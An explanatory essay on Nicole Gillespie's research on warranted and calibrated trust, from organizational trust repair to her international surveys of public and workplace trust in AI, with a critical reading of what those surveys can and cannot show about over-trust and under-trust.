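# Nicole Gillespie on warranted and calibrated trust in AI

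## Trust and trustworthiness in Gillespie's research on organizations

Nicole Gillespie holds the Chair of Trust at Melbourne Business School and leads large international surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence (AI). She trained in psychology and management, and before she turned to AI she studied how to measure trust inside organizations, how employers lose it and how they can win it back. She and her co-authors argue that people should trust an AI system as much as it deserves, so more trust is sometimes worse. The argument rests on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness that management researchers had drawn by the mid-1990s.

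Trust is a state of mind in the person who trusts. In a common definition from a cross-disciplinary account by Rousseau and colleagues (1998), reported by Irlenbusch (2026) in *Human Trust in AI*, trust is a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of how another party will behave. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had already put vulnerability at the center, adding that the trusting party accepts it whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This let them distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will risk bringing him bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her.

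Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidate qualities to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the skills that matter in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill toward the trusting party that goes beyond a wish for profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A small shop owner choosing an accountant, for example, wants someone who knows tax law, cares whether her shop survives, and will not falsify figures. Someone can have one of these qualities and lack another, such as an accountant who is brilliant but dishonest, or kind but bad at tax.

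The owner cannot see these qualities directly. She acts on her beliefs about them, and it is beliefs that drive the model of Mayer and colleagues, whose diagram carries the label "perceived trustworthiness". Her beliefs may be wrong, which gives four possible situations:

| | The accountant deserves trust | The accountant does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner trusts** | She hands over the books and gets sound work | Over-trust: she hands over the books and exposes herself to errors or theft |
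| **The owner does not trust** | Under-trust: she does the books herself and loses good help | She keeps the books and avoids a loss |

Over-trust means trusting a party more than its trustworthiness justifies, and under-trust means trusting it less than its trustworthiness justifies. A campaign that made owners more trusting of accountants would help those who have overlooked a good accountant but harm those who have rightly avoided a bad one.

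In *The Right Amount of Trust*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, economists found that people's income first rises and then falls as their trust in others increases. They interpret this to mean that very trusting people take too many social risks and are cheated more often, while very suspicious people avoid being cheated but miss profitable opportunities. They estimate that trusting too much or too little costs a person about as much income as not going to college. The pattern is a correlation, and income may also affect how much people trust, but it fits the idea that the best level of trust is somewhere in the middle.

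Mayer and colleagues treated trustworthiness as a continuum and ability as specific to a domain, so the same accountant may deserve full trust with a tax return but very little with the choice of a pension fund. Trust is calibrated when its level matches how trustworthy the party is for the task at hand. Warranted trust also requires good reasons. If an owner picks an honest accountant because she likes his office, her trust matches his merits only by luck. Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) applied these concepts to AI in *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote that trust without good reasons "amounts to hope or blind faith". They treated good reasons and positive expectations as much the same thing, but a skilled fraudster's client can have very positive expectations without good reasons for them.

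### Measuring willingness to trust

Gillespie's early contribution was the Behavioral Trust Inventory of 2003, a questionnaire that measures willingness to rely on another person and to disclose information to them. For the shop owner, reliance might mean letting the accountant file a return that she has not checked, and disclosure might mean telling him about a debt she has hidden from the bank. Heyns and Rothmann (2015) explain in *Dimensionality of trust* that Gillespie chose to measure willingness rather than opinion because a person can regard someone as trustworthy and still decline to depend on them. A questionnaire about the other party's good qualities would therefore measure perceived trustworthiness, not trust.

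Heyns and Rothmann gave 539 employees of South African companies the inventory and a separate questionnaire about how trustworthy they considered their direct leaders. Trust and belief in trustworthiness were distinct but strongly associated. Employees who were more trusting in general were more inclined to see their leader as trustworthy, and their general disposition was linked to trust in the leader through that belief. The study questioned a convenience sample at one time, so it cannot establish cause, but it suggests that a rating of someone's trustworthiness partly reflects the person who gives it.

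A scale of this kind measures how much people trust, but not whether they should, because every answer comes from the person doing the trusting. Two shop owners may have identical scores although one employs an honest accountant and the other an embezzler. Asking them how trustworthy the accountant seems would not help, because the embezzler's employer also thinks well of him. To judge either score too high or too low, a researcher needs separate evidence about the accountant, such as an audit. The same limit applies to the scale that Gillespie later adapted for her AI surveys. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, also observed that most research measures trust at a single moment and so reveals little about how it develops.

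### Repairing trust after an organization fails

Gillespie's work on broken trust focuses much more on the other party's conduct. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, asked how an employer can regain its staff's trust after an accounting fraud, a fatal accident or a similar disaster. They noted that new employees tend to start with high trust and take the employer's trustworthiness for granted until something contradicts it. After a failure, employees become watchful, give bad news more weight than good, and read sinister motives into ordinary mistakes. Employees can therefore trust too much before a scandal and too little after a genuine reform, although Gillespie and Dietz did not put it in those terms.

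Gillespie and Dietz also held that failures on this scale rarely have a single cause. After the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, early accounts blamed individual employees, but the official investigation found management lapses, unclear responsibilities, poor training and inadequate maintenance. They therefore looked at the whole organization, including its leadership, culture, strategy and internal rules, as well as its outside regulators and public reputation.

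Their process has four stages:

1. **Immediate response.** Senior leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret and announce a full investigation. They also stop any cause they can already identify, for example by withdrawing a product or suspending the people directly implicated. An apology that accepts specific blame usually has to wait, because nobody yet knows the causes.
2. **Diagnosis.** Investigators establish what went wrong across the organization, and the organization publishes what they find. Haste produces wrong answers, while delay lets rumors spread and leaves faults in place.
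3. **Reform.** The organization changes whatever contributed to the failure. Where the diagnosis shows that it was responsible, it apologizes and compensates those it harmed.
4. **Evaluation.** The organization checks whether the reforms work and corrects those that do not.

Gillespie and Dietz described two mechanisms that apply in all four stages. "Distrust regulation" uses rules, monitoring, sanctions and changed incentives to make a repetition less likely. "Trustworthiness demonstration" is conduct that displays ability, benevolence and integrity, such as an apology, compensation or a promise kept. An accounting firm whose partner has stolen from a client might require two signatures on every transfer, repay the client and apologize. The second signature helps prevent another theft, which the apology cannot do, but it is not evidence that the firm cares about its clients. Gillespie and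 Dietz argued that an organization needs both mechanisms, because removing people's reasons for distrust does not give them a reason to trust.

They expected the balance between constraints and displays of trustworthiness to depend on the kind of failure. A display of competence is persuasive after a failure of ability because competence is hard to fake, but a display of honesty is less persuasive after a fraud because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. Constraints should therefore be more effective than displays after a failure of integrity.

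This is a large part of why the model relies on reform to restore trust. If the faults remain, the failure is likely to recur, and trust is much harder to repair after a repeated violation. Employees can also see from the inside whether a new code of conduct has changed anything or whether managers still reward staff for hitting targets by any means, and they may expose a cover-up to colleagues and the press. Gillespie and Dietz therefore wanted the signals from every part of the organization to agree, and they doubted that a single measure, or a statement from the chief executive, would convince employees. They added that constraints work better when an organization adopts them voluntarily, because staff may think it follows imposed rules out of fear of punishment.

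Nevertheless, all of Gillespie and Dietz's propositions treat employees' perceptions as the outcome. Reform matters in their model because reassurance without it tends to fail, which is an empirical claim about how much employees can find out. They recommended evaluating the reforms but did not consider this essential, because perceptions can recover without it. But if trust is to be warranted, checking whether the reforms worked can hardly be optional.

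The 2009 article is also theoretical and presents no new data. Several of its propositions draw on laboratory experiments between two people, although Gillespie and Dietz thought that the assumptions of such experiments carry over poorly to organizations. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014) later published a case study, *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, of a British utility that had manipulated its data. According to *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015), the company apologized without reservation, paid £10.6 million in compensation to customers and more than £2.5 million in fines, and replaced its senior managers and board. Its reputation recovered, but because it took all these steps together, the case cannot separate the effect of the reforms from that of the money and the apologies.

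The role of rules is the most doubtful part of the model. Bachmann and colleagues cited earlier research in which legalistic remedies restored trust after failures of competence but not after failures of integrity, close to the reverse of what Gillespie and Dietz had predicted. The conflict is only partial, because "distrust regulation" in the 2009 model also includes changes to an organization's culture. Bachmann and colleagues concluded that rules need the support of such changes after a breach of integrity. They pointed to Siemens, the German engineering company, which imposed strict internal rules after a bribery scandal. Outsiders regained confidence, but employees found the rules stifling.

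A more basic worry, which follows from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, is that people may cooperate without trusting at all if controls are tight enough. Bachmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that transparency replaces trust instead of restoring it. They replied that open information gives people firmer grounds for judging an organization trustworthy, which then allows them to trust it in matters they cannot observe. This reply is good when the information reveals something about the organization's character, but weaker when people learn only that someone is monitoring it.

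### Earlier arguments for well-placed trust

The view that trust can be excessive predates Gillespie's work. Mayer and colleagues had described people who repeatedly trust where most others would see no warrant for it, and people who refuse to trust whatever the circumstances. In *The structure of optimal trust*, Wicks, Berman and Jones (1999) called trust a conditional good and recommended that researchers study "optimal trust", a mixture of trust and distrust that suits the context. They expected firms to perform better when their managers achieved it with customers, suppliers and other stakeholders.

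The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argued that more trust is a "stupid aim" in *What we don't understand about trust*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London. She wanted "more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy", and cited the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. Her tests of trustworthiness are competence, honesty and reliability, which overlap heavily with the three qualities of Mayer and colleagues but leave out benevolence. She also held that nobody can rebuild trust directly, because other people give it. In her view, an institution can only be trustworthy and offer usable evidence that it is, which is close to what Gillespie and Dietz recommend.

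Two of O'Neill's arguments challenge Gillespie's methods. O'Neill regarded opinion polls as poor guides to trust because pollsters ask about whole classes of people, when a sensible person would first ask "To do what?" She also warned that systems of accountability can defeat their own purpose, citing a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. Rules and monitoring like those Gillespie and Dietz propose may have the same problem.

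Gillespie and Dietz cite neither O'Neill nor the 1999 article, which appeared in the same journal as theirs. Bachmann and colleagues do not cite them either, although they refer to a later book that Wicks co-edited. They encountered the idea of optimal trust in one of the four papers they were introducing for a special issue. In that paper, *Reorienting and recalibrating inter-organizational relationships*, Stevens, MacDuffie and Helper (2015) defined optimal trust as neither excessive nor insufficient, and studied how Honda and Nissan managed relations with their suppliers. Nissan decided that trust had grown complacent, so it offered long-standing suppliers less generous terms and dropped those that refused them. Bachmann and colleagues counted this as a form of trust repair, and acknowledged in the same essay that distrust can be rational when the other party behaves badly.

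## What Gillespie and her colleagues say about trusting AI

Gillespie's work on AI, which began with an Australian survey in 2020, puts a machine and the people who run it in the place of the employer or the accountant. No single text contains her whole argument for calibrated trust. Put together from several that she wrote with colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. To trust an AI system is to accept vulnerability to it because one expects it to behave well.
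2. If that expectation is wrong, someone suffers a loss, so trust should rest on good reasons.
3. Good reasons track how well the system performs the task at hand and how well the organization behind it governs its use.
4. Organizations and governments should therefore make AI systems trustworthy before they ask anyone to trust them.
5. They should then help people judge which systems deserve trust, and for which tasks.

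When a driver applies for car insurance and an AI system sets her premium, she is vulnerable because the system may overcharge her or use personal data she never meant to share. An independent audit that found the company's premiums accurate and fair would give her good reason to expect a fair price, but a pleasant website would not.

### The 2020 model of trustworthy AI

Gillespie and her colleagues began with advice on making AI systems trustworthy, in a 2020 guide for companies written with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020). *Achieving Trustworthy AI* adapts the three qualities of Mayer and colleagues to machines. An AI system has ability if it suits its purpose and reliably produces accurate output. It has integrity if it keeps to commonly accepted ethical principles, respects human rights and complies with the law. Benevolence becomes "humanity",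 which requires designers to aim for good outcomes for users and other people, and at least to avoid harming them.

Benevolence had meant goodwill toward the person who trusts, and a pricing system has no goodwill. Humanity depends on design and effects, so an investigator can look for it in a machine. Mayer and colleagues had defined integrity by principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, whereas the 2020 definition uses public standards. That suits an argument about warranted trust, because the driver's approval no longer determines whether the insurer's system has integrity.

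The guide covers 22 points at which an AI system can forfeit trust, in six areas of practice, with a short description of good practice for each. The right-hand column applies them to the insurer:

| Area | What it covers | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Organizational alignment** | Strategy, operating model, people and culture, accountability | Name an executive who answers for the pricing system |
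| **Data** | Quality, traceability | Trace every item in a customer's record to its source |
| **Algorithms** | Transparency, performance, robustness, reproducibility | Test the system before launch and keep logs that allow staff to reproduce an old quote |
| **Security** | Information security, attacks on the system, re-identification | Stop outsiders from matching anonymous records to named drivers |
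| **Legal** | AI regulation, data privacy, business conduct | Check the system against privacy and insurance law, and repeat the check when the law changes |
| **Ethics** | Avoiding harm, fairness, shared benefits, explainability, contestability, human oversight | Let a driver challenge her premium before a person who can change it |

Gillespie and colleagues wanted the six areas to work together, and advised companies to match their effort to the risk a system poses. They give the example of a large technology firm that abandoned its recruitment system because it had learned to favor men for technical jobs. Neither secure servers nor a sound corporate strategy that the engineers never heard about would have prevented this bias.

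The reason they gave for this work was largely AI adoption. They reported that many Australians would not share data with AI systems or rely on their output, and warned that "this general suspicion will slow the potential advance of AI." They did not ask in that passage whether the suspicion was justified, although on the same page they listed biased, inaccurate and intrusive systems that would justify much of it.

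### Good reasons and over-trust in the 2021 review

Lockey and colleagues made the case against excessive trust a year later, in a review of 102 articles on what leads people to trust AI. They defined trust as resting on positive expectations about another entity's "intentions or behaviour". The "or" lets the definition apply to machines, since the driver can expect the system to price her policy correctly without thinking it has intentions. Lockey and colleagues wrote that such expectations of AI can concern whether a system has the right functions, works reliably and is helpful.

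Gillespie and her colleagues said that trust without good reasons is only hope or blind faith, and they meant this as part of the definition of trust. This is hard to reconcile with their description of over-trust as trusting AI more than its capabilities warrant, and with their warning against encouraging people "to trust without 'good reasons'". If blind faith is not trust, a driver who believes blindly in the pricing system cannot be over-trusting it. The argument works better if good reasons are a standard for judging trust and not part of its definition. The driver's blind faith is then unwarranted trust, which is what Gillespie and her colleagues warned against.

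The warning is about manipulation. Lockey and colleagues observed that most experiments had tested whether some feature, such as an explanation or a humanlike appearance, increased trust, and pointed out that "high trust is not always appropriate". An explanation may benefit someone other than the person who receives it. If the insurer tells the driver that her premium reflects "your individual profile", she may feel better informed while only the insurer gains. Lockey and colleagues therefore called for research into what makes people trust "optimally", in a "well calibrated manner".

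They also held that the relevant evidence depends on who is trusting. A professional who works with an AI system risks losing skills and being blamed for its errors. A customer risks unfair treatment and loss of privacy. Society faces dangers that may not show up in any one transaction, such as mass surveillance or the concentration of power in a few companies. The right level of trust in an AI system can therefore differ depending on whose trust it is. The driver could have good reasons to accept her own quote while a regulator had good reasons to worry about the same system.

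### From acceptance to calibration

Little of this appears in what the team told a general audience. In the executive summary of their 17-country survey, *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) wrote that "to drive adoption" people need to be confident that AI is in responsible hands. They put their account of what influences trust under the heading "How can AI become more accepted?" and described four pathways: stronger laws and institutions, visible benefits, lower risks and better public understanding. Stronger laws and lower risks would also make AI more deserving of trust, but a publicity campaign about its benefits, which they thought would probably help, would not. They even recommended human oversight of AI decisions as a "trust-enhancing practice", though its main value is surely that a person may catch an error, whether or not trust rises.

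Two years later, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) took a different tone in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a report on 47 countries. They cautioned against treating the lower trust in advanced economies as "a deficit" and suggested that it may be "appropriate rational caution". They wrote that well-placed trust rests on "informed and accurate assessments" of what AI systems offer, where they fall short and what safeguards exist. Where trust is high, they wanted people to guard against "overconfidence and complacency".

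Gillespie and her colleagues applied the same standard to the workplace. They wrote that high levels of trust and use "are not simply end goals", and that employees should learn what a system can do, where it fails and whether it suits the task. They proposed building this training into onboarding, project work and performance reviews, so that staff develop "well-calibrated trust". They told leaders to ensure that "trust is earned, not assumed", and employees to validate AI output when it is important for their work.

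"Rational caution" about AI can still be badly calibrated. Gillespie and colleagues explained the caution by how people perceive the use and governance of AI, and by how little many of them know about it. Someone who knows nothing about a system that detects tumors may be sensible to hold back, but if the system is excellent, she is under-trusting it. Showing that low trust in advanced economies is well placed would require evidence about the systems people there encounter.

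Gillespie and her colleagues changed what they tell companies and governments, most likely because chatbots spread after 2022. This is hardly a change of mind, since they had already called for calibrated trust in the 2021 review. Their later survey covered conduct at work, and many employees admitted to relying on AI output without evaluating it. Their articles for the news site The Conversation show a similar change. In 2023 Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, in *A survey of over 17,000 people*, asked "can we trust the technology?" and described what people expect of AI before they will trust it. In 2025 Gillespie and Lockey, in *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*, focused on users and wrote that "a concerning number" were taking serious risks, for instance by uploading sensitive information.

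Adoption remained a goal throughout. In the 2025 report, Gillespie and her colleagues decline to call low trust a deficit, but they begin the same sentence by calling it "a challenge to AI adoption". Speaking alone in Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), Gillespie describes public trust as "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". She also mentions risk from "complacent and non-transparent use", recommends "effective governance and training", and sees a growing need for "reassurance" that organizations use AI safely. "Complacent" is the closest she comes there to mentioning over-trust, and she does not use "calibrated".

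KPMG's role may partly explain this. Its staff co-wrote the 2020 guide, and it helped to fund the 2023 and 2025 studies, although the university team states that it conducted the 2025 research independently. In the same announcement from Melbourne Business School, KPMG's global head of AI promotes the firm's own "Trusted AI" approach for clients. A company in that business gains when its customers adopt AI and when they pay for assurance. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to keep the aims of adoption and calibration separate. Both aims favour more use when people avoid a good system, but calibration requires less use when many people adopt a bad one. Gillespie and her colleagues advise encouraging adoption and critical engagement at the same time, which gives little help in the second case.

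### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the argument because they think AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, examined three families of accounts of trust. On affective accounts, people who trust expect the other party to act from goodwill. On normative accounts, they hold the other party responsible for what it does. AI systems cannot be trusted in either sense because they have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. They can be trusted in the sense used by rational accounts, which treat trust as a kind of prediction about the other party's behavior, but Ryan regarded this as mere reliance. For example, a driver relies on her brakes, but if they fail she may feel betrayed by the mechanic, not by the brakes.

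Ryan was criticizing the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose principles for trustworthy AI Gillespie and her colleagues used in their surveys. Ryan's worry was partly practical, because people who call machines trustworthy may hold their developers and users less responsible.

Zanotti, Petrolo, Chiffi and colleagues (2024) defended the notion of trustworthy AI in *Keep trusting!* They accepted that trust in AI differs from trust between people, but argued that the two share a core, and that the word "reliable" leaves out the values involved in designing and using AI. The insurer's system might predict the cost of accidents very accurately, but do so by penalizing people for living in poor neighborhoods. Many would call it reliable but not trustworthy. The 2020 model includes integrity and humanity to cover such cases.

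A further reply to Ryan's objection can be found in a 2020 text, where Gillespie and colleagues wrote that trust depends on expectations about AI systems "and those developing and deploying the systems". The insurer's managers can be honest or negligent, and a court can hold them responsible, so the objection does not apply to trust in them. It also does not weaken the practical advice much, because if "reliance" replaces "trust" in all five steps, it is still wise to match it to the evidence. The objection is a bigger problem for surveys, because a person who says she trusts AI may be thinking of the software, the company that sells it or the state that regulates it, and these may deserve quite different levels of trust.

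A disagreement about trustworthiness is harder to deal with. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "Trustworthy AI" to four competing worldviews. Calibrating trust requires a measure of trustworthiness to compare it with. The insurer can measure ability by comparing predicted with actual claims, but integrity and humanity have no such measure, and a list of 22 points does not determine how far unfairness should count against accuracy. An engineer and a civil liberties lawyer could inspect the same pricing system, agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the driver trusts it too much.

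### How a layperson could know

Even an agreed standard would be difficult for the driver to apply. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) contrast two ways of establishing that an AI system is reliable. Transparency means opening the system's workings to inspection. Computational reliabilism relies on evidence that the system usually gets things right, such as tests and a record of success, even if nobody can follow how it does so. The driver can't do either from home. Lockey and colleagues chose car insurance to illustrate this problem. Insurers reportedly use thousands of data points, including whether a customer drinks tap or bottled water, and an average customer could not possibly understand exactly how these led to a decision.

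Gillespie and her colleagues' answer is governance and AI literacy. Drawing on earlier work, Lockey and colleagues suggested that making systems "verifiably trustworthy" through governance may be more important than explaining particular outcomes. This view is closer to reliabilism than to transparency. The driver does not need to know how the system uses her drinking habits if a competent inspector has checked its premiums. An inspector can also compare thousands of customers and find discrimination that no single customer could see. In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues asked governments to enforce AI laws and make them better known, and recommended that companies use independent audits.

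The driver still has to know whether the inspector deserves trust, as she does with food and aircraft. But it is often easier to find out whether an inspector is independent and has a good record than to evaluate an algorithm. This only helps where inspectors exist, and Gillespie and colleagues described many countries as still at an early stage of designing or implementing AI regulation. Where nobody has checked the insurer's system, governance cannot yet give the driver good reasons to trust it.

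AI literacy helps mainly where users can check the output. An employee who has learned that chatbots invent references can look up the ones in her report, but the same course wouldn't help the driver detect an unfair premium from a single quote. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with more AI literacy engage more critically with AI and also trust it more, and they took this as support for training. But if training improves calibration, it should raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, and researchers can't separate these effects by asking people how much they trust AI in general.

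## What the surveys show about too much and too little trust

Gillespie's largest survey of trust in AI ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. She and her colleagues questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, at least 1,000 in each, and matched the national samples to official figures on age, gender and region. They randomly assigned each respondent a description of one kind of AI to read: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general.

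The team measured trust with seven questions, adapted from Gillespie's earlier scale, about people's willingness to rely on an AI system, share information with it, and trust it. Nine other items measured how trustworthy people thought AI was, for example whether they believed that most AI applications produce accurate output and are safe to use.

The survey found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither. (Melbourne Business School announced that more than half were "unwilling to trust AI", counting the 19% as unwilling.) A larger share, 58%, saw AI systems as trustworthy. More people had confidence in AI's ability to give accurate and helpful output (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%).

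Gillespie and colleagues attributed the gap between the 58% who thought AI was trustworthy and the 46% who were willing to trust it to the risk of relying on it. People who rely on a system can lose something if it fails, whereas they risk nothing by agreeing that it is accurate. The gap therefore may not mean that one person in eight under-trusts AI.

### Why the percentages do not reveal over-trust

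Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. The survey measured what people believe about AI and did not test any AI systems, so its results cannot show whether Finns trust too little, Nigerians trust too much, or both are right about the systems they encounter.

Suppose that hospitals in Helsinki and Lagos use the same program to read chest X-rays. If it is equally accurate in both, Finnish and Nigerian patients who trust it to very different degrees cannot all be well calibrated. But the program may be less accurate in one hospital because its developers trained it on patients unlike those treated there. A researcher would need to know its error rate in both places before calling anyone too trusting. Gillespie and colleagues also suggested that AI fills gaps in emerging economies, where professional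 help may be scarce. A patient who cannot reach a doctor may be wise to rely on a mediocre system, but the lack of a doctor does not make the system more trustworthy.

The healthcare results suggest that people's answers depend little on the systems themselves. People trusted AI in healthcare more than any other kind in 42 of the 47 countries, yet only 18% of those who answered questions about it had any experience with it, compared with 50% for generative AI. The team attributed the higher trust partly to people's confidence in doctors. Such trust could be warranted, even among people who know nothing about the systems, if doctors test them well, but not if doctors accept whatever the vendor tells them.

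### Careless use at work

The survey's best evidence of over-trust comes from employees who use AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues reported that 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it and that 56% had made mistakes because of AI. Both totals include people who answered "rarely":

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relied on AI output without evaluating it** | 34% | 24% | 42% |
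| **Put less effort into work because of AI** | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| **Made mistakes in work due to AI** | 44% | 25% | 31% |

Large shares of respondents still answered "sometimes" or more often. The shares were higher among students, 49% of whom reported using AI output without evaluating it and 39% of whom reported making mistakes. The true figures may be higher, since people dislike admitting carelessness even in an anonymous survey.

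Relying on unchecked output is not always over-trust, however. Answers to the survey question do not separate employees who let a chatbot shorten an office party invitation, which needs little checking, from those who let it summarize a contract. Some employees may also rely on AI without trusting it much. Almost half of those surveyed feared being left behind if they did not use it, and employees under more strain at work reported more careless use.

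Mistakes are stronger evidence because something went wrong, but people can only report the mistakes they notice. An employee who never checks AI output could honestly answer that AI has never led her into an error. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of employees in Australia had relied on AI output without evaluating it, which is below the global average, while 59% had made mistakes, which is slightly above it, perhaps because people who check more also catch more mistakes.

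The team also modeled what predicts "critical engagement", which includes verifying AI output and considering a tool's limitations. Employees who trusted AI more engaged less critically, even after controlling for AI literacy and other factors (standardized coefficient −.24). Gillespie and colleagues inferred that too much trust may discourage scrutiny. But the same result could occur if employees' trust were perfectly calibrated, because those with reliable tools would trust them more and check them less. To demonstrate over-trust, researchers would have to show that trusting employees check too little when their tools often fail.

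The effect of training is also unclear. Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically most of the time (53%, against 40% of those without it), but they also reported more careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). How often they used AI did not fully explain the difference. Lockey and Gillespie later wrote in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that AI literacy and training are associated with "fewer errors". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 figures, because the measure of careless or inappropriate use includes mistakes. Training may make people overconfident or better at recognizing their own carelessness.

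### The fall in trust from 2022 to 2024

In 17 countries, the team could compare the new answers with those from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, the share who saw them as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Average scores on seven-point scales changed less, from 4.3 to 4.0 for reliance and from 4.8 to 4.6 for trustworthiness, so many people may have moved only from slightly willing to neutral. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed different people each time, so the data do not show who changed their minds.

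Gillespie and colleagues thought this decline partly reflected learning. Employees' trust in AI at work had also fallen, and the team thought chatbots' errors and "hallucinations" (plausible but false statements) had probably prompted "a healthy recalibration". They explained the public's declining reliance in a similar way. This is plausible, since 54% of people with experience of the AI they were asked about had encountered or observed inaccurate results. But some of the team's other findings don't fit this explanation well.

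If people had learned what AI can and cannot do, they would probably report knowing more about it. But self-reported knowledge of AI did not change on average, and in both years about a third of people did not know that common technologies such as social media use AI. This does not rule out such learning, because someone can learn that chatbots invent facts without feeling better informed about AI in general. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the public comparison excludes generative AI, which the team first asked about in 2024. The fall from 52% to 43% concerns AI in general, in healthcare and in human resources, and learning that chatbots invent references is a poor reason to lose trust in a system that detects tumors.

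Across all 17 countries, employees' trust in AI tended to fall less where their use of it grew faster, with a correlation of roughly .75. In the United States, the share of employees using AI rose from 37% to 66%, and their average trust in it edged up from 4.1 to 4.2. In Japan, use barely changed (49% to 51%), but trust fell from 4.2 to 3.6, more than in any other country. It therefore seems unlikely that experience with AI alone explains the decline in trust, although national averages can obscure changes in individuals, and use had little room to grow in countries like India, where 89% of employees already used AI in 2022.

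Unjustified distrust could produce the same fall in the averages. In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of people willing to rely on each system:

| | Hospital system that is right 95% of the time | Legal chatbot that is right 60% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **2024, if people recalibrate** | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| **2024, if people distrust all AI more** | 60% | 60% | 60% |

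The average falls from 70% to 60% either way, but only people who recalibrate learn to tell the good system from the bad one. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ask them about particular systems and tasks, and measure how often each system fails. Knowing what errors each person had encountered would also help, because someone whose chatbot misquoted a statute has good reason to trust its legal answers less, but a person who rejects the hospital system after reading about that chatbot is probably under-trusting it.

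Surveys from 2026 show continued unease but do not settle the matter. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI are nearly equal worldwide, often in the same people. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) reports that the share of people in Australia and New Zealand who say they understand AI well has roughly doubled since 2025. If they really do understand it better, they are more likely to recalibrate their trust, but people may also feel that they understand a tool because they use it every day.

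Other recent findings are about trust in AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself, and Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* described growing distrust of AI brands such as OpenAI and Palantir. A person can have good reasons to distrust a company whose product works well, so these results do not show whether people trust AI systems too little.

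### Trust as a means to adoption

Gillespie and colleagues also tested which beliefs and experiences predict trust. They grouped these into the same four pathways as in their 2023 report and estimated the strength of each:

- **Institutional (.62):** believing that current laws and safeguards are adequate, and having confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI.
- **Motivational (.23):** expecting benefits from AI.
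- **Knowledge (.11):** having AI training, and feeling able to understand and use AI.
- **Uncertainty (−.08):** being concerned about the risks of AI.

The numbers are standardized coefficients. The first means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the institutional measure score .62 standard deviations higher on trust when the other factors are equal.

The strongest predictor of trust is a belief about safeguards and institutions, and that belief can be badly informed. While 43% of people considered current safeguards adequate, 83% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so many who felt protected cannot have had a particular law in mind. People in countries covered by the European Union's AI Act rated regulation no more adequate than people in other advanced economies did, although the Act's first obligations took effect only after the survey.

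The coefficient of .62 may also be inflated. One item in the institutional measure is about whether there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI, which is almost a question about trust. The model's measure of trust combines willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness, which Gillespie kept apart in her 2003 questionnaire.

Trust correlated at .70 with acceptance of AI and at .48 with its use. Gillespie and colleagues called trust "a key driver" of acceptance, but warned in their notes on method that their data cannot establish causes. Respondents answered all the questions at one time, and people who already approve of AI may say they trust it for that reason.

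These correlations are the team's main evidence that trust matters, but taken alone they support maximizing trust. The workplace results better support calibration. Trust at work correlated at .46 with how often employees used AI, but its coefficient was only .05 in a model that included AI literacy and employer support. Trust had a much stronger link to less critical engagement, at −.24. If these figures reflect causes, raising employees' trust without changing anything else would increase their use of AI very little and reduce their scrutiny of it considerably. AI literacy predicted both more use and more critical engagement.

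### Assurance mechanisms and KPMG's role

Eighty-three percent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance mechanisms, which are practices meant to ensure and signal trustworthy use. The most popular was a right to opt out of having one's data used (86%), followed by several others, including accuracy monitoring and the possibility of human intervention (84% each). Assurance by an independent third party was the least popular, at 74%.

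Such mechanisms could raise trust without making a system more trustworthy. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects one in ten good applicants for a loan. An employee with enough time to review the rejected applications might reduce the error rate to one in fifty. If she has to approve 400 decisions an hour, she will catch almost none of the errors. The bank could advertise "human oversight" in both cases, and customers might trust it equally, but in the second case the advertisement would encourage over-trust.

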